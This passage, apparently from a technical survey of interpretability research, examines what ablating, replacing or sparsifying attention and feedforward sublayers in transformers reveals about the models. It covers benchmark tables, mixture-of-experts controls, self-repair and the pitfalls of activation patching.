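Most of these benchmarks have short prompts, which require little attention beyond nearby words. He and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-2-7B with an extended context window on a task that depends on reading a long prompt. The model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, using labelled examples in prompts of 2,000 to 14,000 tokens.

| Sublayers deleted | Without attention sublayers | Without feedforward sublayers |
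|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 58.6 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 39.0 |

Feedforward sublayers still matter more, but deleting eight attention sublayers now lowers the score by 17.6 points. He and colleagues describe this as maintaining performance, but that is true for at most two deletions. Each score is based on only 100 test messages per prompt length, and the paper has no short-prompt results for the same model, so part of the loss may come from this model rather than the task.

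In Falcon-H1-0.5B, the performance lost depends more strongly on the task. Each of the model's 36 layers runs attention alongside Mamba-2, which carries information forward in a fixed-size running state. Borobia and colleagues removed one of the two from a third of the layers at a time, kept the feedforward computation, and tested the model on maths (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Layers affected | GSM8K without attention | GSM8K without Mamba-2 | MMLU without attention | MMLU without Mamba-2 |
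|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 40.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Early third | 4.0 | 2.0 | 27.8 | 25.5 |
| Middle third | 0.0 | 28.0 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| Late third | 26.0 | 16.0 | 55.3 | 53.8 |

Removing attention or Mamba-2 from the middle third of the layers lowers the MMLU score by about the same amount, but only removing attention reduces the maths score to zero. Each altered model answered only 50 maths problems, so a score of zero is compatible with a true score of up to about 7 percent. The sample is large enough to show that removing attention from the middle layers hurts maths more than removing Mamba-2 does. It is too small to show that attention matters more for maths in the middle layers than in the early ones, where the model still got two answers right after attention was removed.

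The metric can also change how components rank in importance. Falcon scores 22.8 on MMLU without any attention and 22.4 without any Mamba-2. Both scores are near guessing, so they can't show which removal does more damage. Perplexity differs much more, rising from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without Mamba-2.

### Which model, and which layers

Older transformers tolerate the loss of attention better than some newer ones. Tropeano and colleagues deleted up to 16 attention sublayers in five models, again choosing by $S$. These are their accuracies on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions:

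| Model | Intact | 8 deleted | 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | 76.3 | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 81.5 | 80.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 83.5 | 77.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 80.5 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The Qwen models lose 17 to 20 points after twelve sublayer deletions, while the other models lose 3 to 5, even though the Qwen models have more layers. In the Qwen models, only the first attention sublayer has a markedly higher $S$ than the rest, so $S$ may be less useful for deciding which of their sublayers to keep.

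Depth also complicates comparisons with random deletion. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers with linear attention and six with full attention. Removing the six full-attention layers, each together with its feedforward sublayer, raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers, repeated for five random choices, gave an average of 41,154. Borobia and colleagues suggest from this that targeted removal can be less damaging than arbitrary removal, but they warn about the variance. One of the five choices included the first layer and gave 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Removing the full-attention layers was therefore more harmful than the average random choice that kept the first layer.

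### Same accuracy, different confidence

A model can keep answering correctly while its probabilities become less trustworthy. Calibration is the match between the two. To measure it, Tropeano and colleagues sort predictions into ten bins by the probability that the model assigns to its answer, then average the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

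where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions are in bin $b$. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right with a confidence of 0.8 on each has an error of 0. If deleting attention lowers its confidence to 0.6 without changing any answer, accuracy is still 80 percent but the calibration error is 0.2.

In the Mistral and Llama models, calibration tended to get worse as more attention sublayers were removed, sometimes while accuracy held steady. But the Qwen models' calibration improved on sentiment classification. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that their confidence and accuracy both fell and ended up closer together.

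They also tested explanations of the models' answers from LIME and Kernel SHAP, two outside methods that run the model on altered prompts to estimate how much each word contributed. An explanation is faithful if the words it ranks highest are the ones the model relies on. One check, called comprehensiveness, removes the top-ranked words and measures how far the model's confidence falls.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting eight attention sublayers from Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy only from 77.7 to 76.5 percent, while the comprehensiveness of LIME explanations fell from 0.282 to 0.112. In Llama-3-8B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 after one deletion but was back up to 0.342 after four, while accuracy stayed at about 82 percent. Such a large, brief swing suggests that the measure can be erratic.

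Comprehensiveness can fall without the explanations getting worse. Suppose removing the top words lowers a model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. If deleting attention reduces both values by a third, to 0.6 and 0.2, the drop is only 0.4, although removing the words still cuts confidence by the same proportion. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower overall confidence may explain part of the result.

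Stable accuracy can also be uninformative. On SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama-2-7B scored 49.4 percent intact and 49.1 percent without 16 attention sublayers. The intact model was already at chance level, so removing sublayers could hardly lower its accuracy.

### What "attention is redundant" means

Several trained transformers lose little accuracy on short questions when a quarter or more of their attention sublayers, mostly late ones, are removed together. The remaining attention sublayers still have to move all the information between positions, and accuracy can fall quickly when too few are left. Llama-3-8B's average over four benchmarks was 67.6 with all its attention sublayers, 67.4 without eight of them, 55.4 without 16 and 38.6 without 20.

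Such a collapse has at least two possible explanations. The ranking may have run out of dispensable sublayers and reached ones the model needs, or the deleted sublayers may have been able to compensate for one another until too few were left. Distinguishing these explanations would require deleting different sets of the same size, including sets that restore a sublayer deleted early and remove a later one instead, because deleting sublayers in a single fixed order cannot separate the two.

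None of these experiments retrained the model after deleting a sublayer, so they measure how much the trained model depends on that sublayer, not whether retraining could make up for its removal. A sublayer whose deletion has little effect on the trained model's performance may still have helped the other sublayers learn during training.

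## Training a model with a sparse sublayer

The deletion experiments left every other weight in the model as it was, so they measured dependence. Training after a replacement, or with the replacement in place from the start, lets the other sublayers change what they compute, so the remaining loss measures replaceability instead. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of the original design with weights $\theta$, $L_R(\theta)$ the loss with a replacement $R$ in place, and $\theta^*$ the weights of the trained model. Then

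$$\text{dependence} = L_R(\theta^*) - L(\theta^*), \qquad \text{lasting cost} = \min_\theta L_R(\theta) - \min_\theta L(\theta)$$

Each minimum is the lowest loss that training reaches within a given budget. A model can depend heavily on a sublayer even when replacing it causes no lasting increase in loss, as with the frozen random attention in Smithline and Mascioli's addition models. The lasting increase is the difference in loss between two trained models, so the unaltered model is a fair baseline only if further training would not improve it. Experimenters can also ablate the retrained model to find which parts now do the computation.

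### Four small feedforward blocks instead of one

A mixture of experts is a feedforward sublayer that is sparse by design. A router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, turns the result into one score per expert, and sends the token to the expert with the highest score. The router picks a whole block of neurons before computing any of them, whereas top-k masking computes every neuron and then picks individual ones.

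In Smithline and Mascioli's models for adding 7, the dense version has 256 hidden neurons and the mixture has four experts with 64 each. Both have about 33,000 feedforward parameters, but each token in the mixture passes through only a quarter of the neurons. The models read and write numbers with the ones digit first, so carries move forward through the sequence. All versions learned the task perfectly or almost perfectly. The table gives the share of output digits that were still correct after one sublayer was zeroed, averaged over five training seeds.

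| Feedforward sublayer | Neurons used per token | Attention zeroed | Feedforward zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| Narrow dense | 64 | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Mixture, learned router | 64 | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| Mixture, frozen random router | 64 | 15.8% | 49.1% |
| Mixture, two experts per token | 128 | – | 18.7% |

Without feedforward output, the dense model is close to guessing among ten digits, while the mixture gets 44.3 percent of the digits right. The mixture's attention sublayer must do some of the adding, because the mixture scored at least 38 percent at every position, and copying the input would get every ones digit wrong. The overall score alone doesn't establish this, since most digits don't change when 7 is added and copying would score 55.6 percent.

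The dense model's score of 32.3 percent without attention is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fourth output digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 possible inputs. A model that always writes 0 there and guesses the other three digits would also score $(99.3 + 3 \times 10)/4 = 32.3$ percent. Smithline and Mascioli also warn that this digit can inflate the score.

The shift is visible without ablation. When the logit of the correct digit was split into contributions from each sublayer, attention supplied about 60 percent of it in the mixture and about 40 percent in the dense model.

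### What the controls isolate

A mixture differs from a dense sublayer in several ways at once. Each token uses fewer neurons, different tokens use different neurons, and the router learns where to send each token.

The narrow dense model, which is as wide as one expert and has no router, has only the first of these differences. It keeps 23.7 percent, 12 points more than the full-width dense model. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the remaining 21 points of the gap to splitting tokens among experts.

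Freezing the router at its random starting weights tests whether learned routing matters. A frozen router still sends similar vectors to the same expert, and the rest of the model can adapt to its choices. Accuracy without the feedforward output was 49.1 percent, no worse than with a learned router. However, results varied so much between seeds that the difference has a standard error of at least 7 points. Five seeds are probably too few to detect a contribution from learned routing even as large as the 12 points attributed to narrowness. The experiment does show that a large shift can happen without a learned router.

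Sending each token to two experts doubles the active neurons and changes nothing else. The score falls to 18.7 percent, below the narrow dense model's, although the tokens still go to different experts. If splitting tokens among experts added a fixed 21 points, the score should have stayed higher. Splitting seems to matter mainly when each token has few neurons available.

Mixtures with gated experts support this reading. Smithline and Mascioli trained the gated mixture at two widths, so they give two figures for it on the addition task. The version with 42 neurons per expert matches the dense model's parameter count, so its figure, 41.7 percent, is the right one for comparing designs. An earlier version, with 64 neurons per expert and about 1.5 times as many parameters, gives 32.5 percent. They ran the random-router control (36.0 percent) and the two-expert control (12.8 percent) only on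 this wider version, so those results should be compared with 32.5 percent.

Smithline and Mascioli also trained a compute-matched version, in which each expert is as wide as the whole gated dense sublayer, 170 neurons. This gives each token as much feedforward computation as in the dense model but requires four times the parameters. Accuracy without the feedforward output was 18.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the gated dense model. The 32-point advantage at equal parameters thus shrinks to about 9 points at equal computation. They acknowledge that the effects of expert width and splitting interact rather than add up. They did not run this test on the ungated mixture.

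The mixture also learned the task perfectly with attention frozen at random values, so lack of capacity can't explain the shift. Smithline and Mascioli conjecture that gradient descent shifts computation to attention when fewer feedforward neurons are active for each token. The controls fit this conjecture, but they compare finished models rather than tracking the shift during training.

### When attention cannot take over

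Adding two numbers modulo 113 needs a nonlinear calculation that one attention sublayer does poorly. Without its feedforward output, the mixture scored 7.5 percent and the dense model 1.3 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for guessing. The mixture scored higher than the dense model, as it did on the addition task, but attention could take over little of the calculation. Learned routing did help training on this task. All five models with a learned router reached 99 percent accuracy, mostly within 10,000 passes through the data, while models with a random router took about three times as long and failed in one run.

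In the histogram task, the model counts how many times each token occurs in a sequence of ten. A linear classifier could read the right count from the stream just after attention 90 percent of the time in the mixture, compared with 76 percent in the dense model, so more of the counting had moved into attention. Zeroing the sublayers did not reveal this shift. Zeroing the feedforward output reduced accuracy to 11.5 percent in the dense model and 12.0 percent in the mixture, and zeroing attention reduced it to 19.2 and 17.0 percent. The shift didn't show up because the mixture still needed the feedforward sublayer to turn the count into an answer.

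When either sublayer was frozen at random values and the rest of the model was trained around it, accuracy on the histogram task stayed above 94 percent in every design. The other sublayer can learn to use a random sublayer's output, but zeroing removes that output entirely. So neither sublayer can replace the other's output in the finished model, even though training can succeed with either one left untrained.

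Changing a sublayer's design can also change the form of a computation without moving it elsewhere in the model. On modular addition, individual neurons in an ordinary dense sublayer tend to respond to a single frequency, rising and falling regularly as the sum increases. Gating lowered a score for this pattern from 0.34 to 0.17, though both figures varied a lot between seeds. The same frequencies were still clear in combinations of neurons, so anyone who masks single neurons in a gated model may miss structure spread across several of them.

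### Fine-tuning the control as well

The effect of a fair baseline is clearest in an experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 attention sublayers. Takashita (2026), in *Reaching Every Position Without Searching*, replaced some of them with a fixed connection to a single earlier position:

$$y_i = W_{\text{self}}\,x_i + W_{\text{off}}\,x_{i-k}$$

The distance $k$ does not depend on the text, so the layer cannot select tokens by relevance. Takashita then trained only the replacements for 2,000 steps on a mixture of Japanese, English and code. The control kept its attention sublayers and trained those at the same positions for the same number of steps. Results are in bits per character on held-out text, where lower is better. The unmodified model scores 3.75 without fine-tuning.

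| Sublayers replaced | Fixed connections | Attention, also fine-tuned | Penalty | Penalty after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 3.70 | 3.48 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 3.73 | 3.31 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 3.84 | 3.10 | 0.74 | – |

Replacing eight attention sublayers raises the loss by 0.43 bits per character relative to the control, and only two can be replaced with almost no increase. The loss with eight replacements is slightly lower than the unmodified model's, but that comparison favors the altered model, which had been trained on this kind of text, unlike the unmodified one.

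The penalty grew with longer training at every setting above two, because attention kept improving while the fixed connections hardly did. A penalty measured after brief fine-tuning can therefore be too low. Takashita had expected longer training to shrink the penalty, since the new layers start from scratch.

However, the penalty includes both what attention already contributed and what trainable attention can learn from new text that fixed connections cannot. With eight sublayers, the control gains 0.44 bits over the unmodified model, so much of the penalty may come from the new learning. Testing on text that resembles the original training data, where the model has less to learn from fine-tuning, would help separate the two. All other weights stayed frozen, so the rest of the model could not adapt. Each figure comes from one training run on a private corpus, so the small differences are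 unreliable.

Fixed connections did much better in models that Takashita trained with them from the start. On a public text corpus, a 16-layer model with only two attention sublayers reached 1.72 bits per character, compared with 1.78 for one with attention throughout, and the scores from the three seeds of each did not overlap. Both models were still improving when training stopped, so the sparse one may only have learned faster. Even so, if replacing a sublayer makes a finished model much worse, that does not mean a model trained without it would have needed it.

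### Replacing attention in groups of three

Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, asked whether sparse attention is easier to replace. They worked with DeiT, a family of 12-layer transformers that classify images, in which the tokens are patches of the picture. Attention in the later layers concentrates on few patches. They replaced three consecutive attention sublayers at a time with Mamba or with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and trained only the new modules for 50 passes through the data. Accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, were as follows:

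| Attention sublayers replaced | Small model, Mamba | Small model, LSTM | Base model, Mamba | Base model, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Layers 1–3 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Layers 4–6 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Layers 7–9 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 74.9 |
| Layers 10–12 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| All 12 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

The last three layers are the easiest to replace in every column. Replacing layers with LSTMs does steadily less harm in deeper groups, as the hypothesis predicts, but with Mamba the other three groups show no consistent order. Sparsity also increases with depth here, so late layers may be easy to replace for a reason other than sparsity, such as having fewer layers after them to magnify an error.

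The baseline is the unmodified model, so these experiments lack a control like Takashita's. Mamba's exact tie in the last group might hide a loss if 50 passes of fine-tuning would have improved the original attention. DeiT had less to gain from fine-tuning than Qwen did, because it had already trained on ImageNet. But extra training clearly matters, since replacing all attention in the base model with LSTMs gave 73.8 percent in this comparison and 79.7 percent after longer training that ended by adjusting the whole network.

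The training procedure matters even for the easiest case. In a separate comparison, Ren, Collins and colleagues replaced the same last three sublayers of the small model with Mamba under a different procedure, and accuracy was 79.3 instead of 79.8, a difference about as large as those between groups in the Mamba columns.

They also made the original model sparser by letting it drop patches as it went along, and the gap between it and a fully replaced version shrank. That fits the idea that sparse attention is easier to imitate, but dropping patches also lowered the original's accuracy, so the replacement had a lower accuracy to match.

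### From softmax to entmax

Entmax is an alternative to softmax that can give a position a weight of exactly zero while remaining trainable by gradient descent. For attention scores $s_i$, the common version is

$$p_i = \big[\tfrac{1}{2}s_i - \tau\big]_+^2$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. The number of nonzero weights depends on the scores, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

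Replacing softmax with entmax in a trained model would immediately change a head's output. In the earlier example with softmax weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 2 and 10, the same scores give entmax weights of 0.74, 0.26 and 0, so the output drops from 2.2 to 1.26. Further training could undo this by reducing the differences between the scores, which would give the third position a nonzero weight again.

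The comparison in Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), *ADASPLASH-2*, is between language models that trained from scratch with one function or the other, so it bears on lasting cost and not on the immediate damage from a swap. They also varied how the models represent position. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, while NAPE gives half of the heads no position information and makes the other half favour nearby tokens. These are average scores for models with a billion parameters:

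| Attention | Short questions | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens | Learning from examples, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, RoPE | 52.5 | 51.4 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Entmax, RoPE | 51.2 | 49.3 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 53.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 53.1 | 54.7 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

On RULER, entmax does worse than softmax when the model uses RoPE and better when it uses NAPE. Whether sparse attention weights hurt performance therefore depends on the positional encoding the model was trained with. Gonçalves and colleagues emphasise the gains on long prompts, which are largest with NAPE.

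Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With NAPE and 8,000-token prompts, entmax raised the score for finding frequent words from 26.3 to 48.3, but lowered the score on one test of retrieval among many keys from 38.6 to 4.6. Finding frequent words requires counting across many positions, and entmax can keep many despite being sparse, because the number it keeps depends on the attention scores.

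### Training away most attention connections

Cutting attention down to a few positions without retraining harms a model once the budget is small enough. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead let finished models learn which connections to give up. They add a random gate to each pair of positions:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

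Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the match between query and key into a probability. If the gate $A_{ij}$ is 0, nothing passes from position $j$ to position $i$ in that head. The model therefore randomly ablates its own connections during training and learns to work without those it rarely opens. The remaining weights keep their softmax values, so a head outputs nothing when all its gates are closed.

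Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{such that} \quad L(\theta) \le \text{target}$$

The algorithm increases the pressure on the gates when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above. An extra term keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent. For GPT-2's 64-token sequences, that is on average fewer than ten connections per head per sequence, so most heads pass nothing to most tokens. Some of the closed connections may have been attention sinks, which receive a softmax head's weight when the head has no information to add.

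The loss targets were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, which raises perplexity by 2 and 4 percent. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss. As in the Qwen experiment, the original loss may not be a fair baseline, especially for GPT-2, because equally long training without gates might have lowered its loss on the new text. Removing connections could therefore have increased GPT-2's loss by more than 0.02.

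Next they looked for circuits in the original and sparse versions of each model. They scored each attention head by swapping in its activation from a contrasting prompt, then kept the highest-scoring heads and replaced the other heads' activations with zero or their mean. On a prompt that requires copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to retain 90 percent of its preference for the right letter, and the sparse version needed nine. Across tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals.

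The circuits have fewer connections partly because the method had already removed all but about one in 450 of GPT-2's connections. The fall in heads is more informative, since both versions have the same total number of heads. But these counts cover only attention. In Smithline and Mascioli's mixture, computation shifted into attention when the feedforward path became narrow, and making attention sparse could likewise shift computation into the feedforward sublayers. In that case, a smaller attention circuit would not mean a simpler computation overall.

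### Whose circuit is it?

Draye and colleagues changed the model's weights, including all of GPT-2's, so the nine-head circuit belongs to a new model. They write that sparsity brings out a minimal backbone underlying the model's behaviour, but also that training lets the model reorganise its connections. If it did, the backbone they found may not have existed before training.

As with transcoders, matching predictions can't settle whether the original model relies on the same heads as the sparse one. By the same selection method, the original needed 61 heads for the same prompt, which counts against treating the two sets as the same. But the method ranks heads one at a time, so it could have missed a smaller set that works.

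The new model starts from the original weights and inherits a great deal from the original model. Its nine heads show a pattern well known from ordinary models, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Training plausibly kept heads that already did this and silenced others that contributed a little.

A direct test would keep the nine heads running in the original GPT-2 and replace the outputs of the other 135 with their means. If the original could still copy the letters, the circuit found in the sparse model would have been present in the original already. If it could not, ablating only those nine heads would show whether the original at least depends on them.

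## Why a measured effect can misplace a computation

Removing the nine heads and keeping only those nine are different tests, and they can support opposite conclusions about the heads. The effect of removing a component depends on what the rest of the model does, so even a carefully measured effect can lead researchers to attribute a computation to the wrong part of the model.

### Substitutes and partners

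Suppose two sublayers, A and B, together put the right answer 4 logits ahead of the competing answer. Each might add 2 logits, either alone might supply all 4, or the model might need both.

| How A and B combine | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 2 |
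| The model needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The interaction is the effect of removing both sublayers minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. When either sublayer is enough, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. When the model needs both, the two individual effects sum to 8, twice the maximum possible effect of 4.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total among the components. It averages what component $k$ contributes over every order in which one could switch on the $m$ components:

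$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}) - f(P_k^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $k$ in the order $\pi$, and $f$ is the output measure with only those switched on. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives this form of the formula but applies it to a classifier that reads attention heads, not to ablations. When either sublayer is enough, the first one switched on contributes 4 and the second 0, so each averages 2 over the two orders. When the model needs both, the second contributes the 4, and each again averages 2. Shapley values therefore give credit to substitutes that single removals miss, but they don't distinguish substitutes from sublayers that are both needed, whereas the interaction does.

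For 24 sublayers, all single and pairwise removals take 300 altered runs per prompt. Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset, or about 16.8 million. Sampling 100 random orders reduces this to 2,400 runs, with a standard error of 0.2 logits in the case where either sublayer is enough. Pairwise removal would still miss the effect of three sublayers that could each supply the answer, because removing any two would leave the third to supply it.

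In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers help write the correct name in the name-completion task (IOI). Removing them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

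To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove the name movers first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. For 141 candidates, this takes 284 runs per prompt. A documented backup outranked another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best attribution score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40 percent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does. The method requires knowing which heads to remove first. If A, B and C could each supply the answer, removing only A would make both B and C seem unimportant, because either could replace the other, and only a larger starting set would reveal them.

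*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports both patterns for induction heads, the kind of copying head found in the sparse GPT-2's nine-head circuit. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 3.6 percent of the gain from copying in GPT-2 large, but up to 63.7 percent in other models. In the four models where removing only those five mattered, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of their group was well over the effect of removing the whole group at once. The same happens with sublayers that the model needs together.

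A cheaper check compares the two directions of activation patching. With $Y$ as the output measure, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compute

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

for each component. The clean and corrupted runs serve all components, so each one adds only two patched runs. If A and B are the only things that differ between the prompts, INT for A is −4 when either is enough and +4 when the model needs both. In GPT-2 small it was negative for a name mover, which has backups, and positive for an earlier head whose output helps the name movers choose the right name.

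INT also equals the difference between the noising and denoising effects, and it grows with the distance between the prompts. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the names, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919. With a less similar prompt the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a localisation method's success on such models is little evidence that it can handle substitutes.

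### Self-repair

Backup heads are one case of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of a loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair for whole attention sublayers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention output at a time with outputs from other prompts, then compared the fall in the top token's logit with the sublayer's direct contribution to that logit. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes in later sublayers offset about 70 percent of the loss. Some later attention sublayers contributed more than before, and late feedforward sublayers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the self-repair.

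*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found repair for many late heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

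Part of the repair involves no component at all, only the inflation of the logits by the final normalisation. If removing a head lowers the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, and no later component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, a figure they describe as directional. They also call it 30 percent of the repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with a repair of 0.3, 30 percent of the contribution would be half of the repair.

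Neurons in later layers also compensate when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases examined. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's output and did less of this once the head was removed. But the neurons that compensated differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 percent of tokens.

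More recent work finds a smaller role for normalisation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and measured what contributed to the repair of 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. Some of the difference from Rushing and Nanda's result comes from the output measure. Rushing and Nanda track the correct token's logit, whereas Gupta and colleagues track a logit difference of about 4.6. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.09 to a difference of 4.6.

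To see how much repair hides, Gupta and colleagues repeated the removal while holding the responding heads at the outputs they had in the normal run. The figures are logit differences on IOI prompts:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with later heads free to respond | Loss with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
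| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ordinary removal makes the retrieval heads look slightly harmful, although they contribute 0.80 logits. Larger models compensate less for the removal, so it understates the heads' contribution by different amounts at different sizes. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, removing the heads causes a loss of 1.77 logits, about twice their direct contribution, presumably because they also fed components that did not compensate. The comparison uses only one trained model per size, so the trend could partly reflect chance differences in training.

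Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one IOI head grew while GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on the task. A head's measured effect may therefore shrink during training because other components compensate better when it is ablated, even if the head still performs the same computation.

Researchers disagree about whether these responses are dormant until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are at work all the time. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that account for over half of the verdict. They moved those neurons gradually from their normal value towards the value for the opposite statement. If a later component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay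 flat and then rise. In 68 of 81 cases it instead followed a sloped line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that component $r$ works against the main neurons, so weakening them also weakens its opposition. Of the 68 components, 52 were of this kind. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the values in between with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output favours or suppresses words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit.

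*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar opposition without removing anything. In five of seven model families, a layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the earlier output increased the opposition, and the response was close to linear. This opposition can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still has backup heads.

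Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. This argument is weaker for ranking sublayers, because one heavily repaired sublayer can rank below several that the model hardly uses.

### Waking a dormant path

A swap can change the answer through a path that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. It arises when the experimenter swaps only the part of an activation that lies along one direction.

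Take a tiny model that has to output its input $x$, which is 1 or −1. The residual stream carries $x$ straight to the output. A feedforward sublayer on the way has two hidden neurons, $n_1 = x$, which the output ignores, and $n_2$, which is always 0 but would count double:

$$\text{output} = x + 0 \cdot n_1 + 2\,n_2$$

When $x = 1$, the neurons are $(1, 0)$. Swapping in the whole sublayer from a run with $x = -1$ gives $(-1, 0)$, and the output stays at 1, as it should, because the sublayer plays no part. Now swap only along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along $v$ by $-\sqrt{2}$, so the new activation is

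$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0, -1)$$

and the output becomes $1 - 2 = -1$. The answer flips just as it would if the sublayer carried $x$. The first neuron supplied the difference between the runs, and the second supplied the influence.

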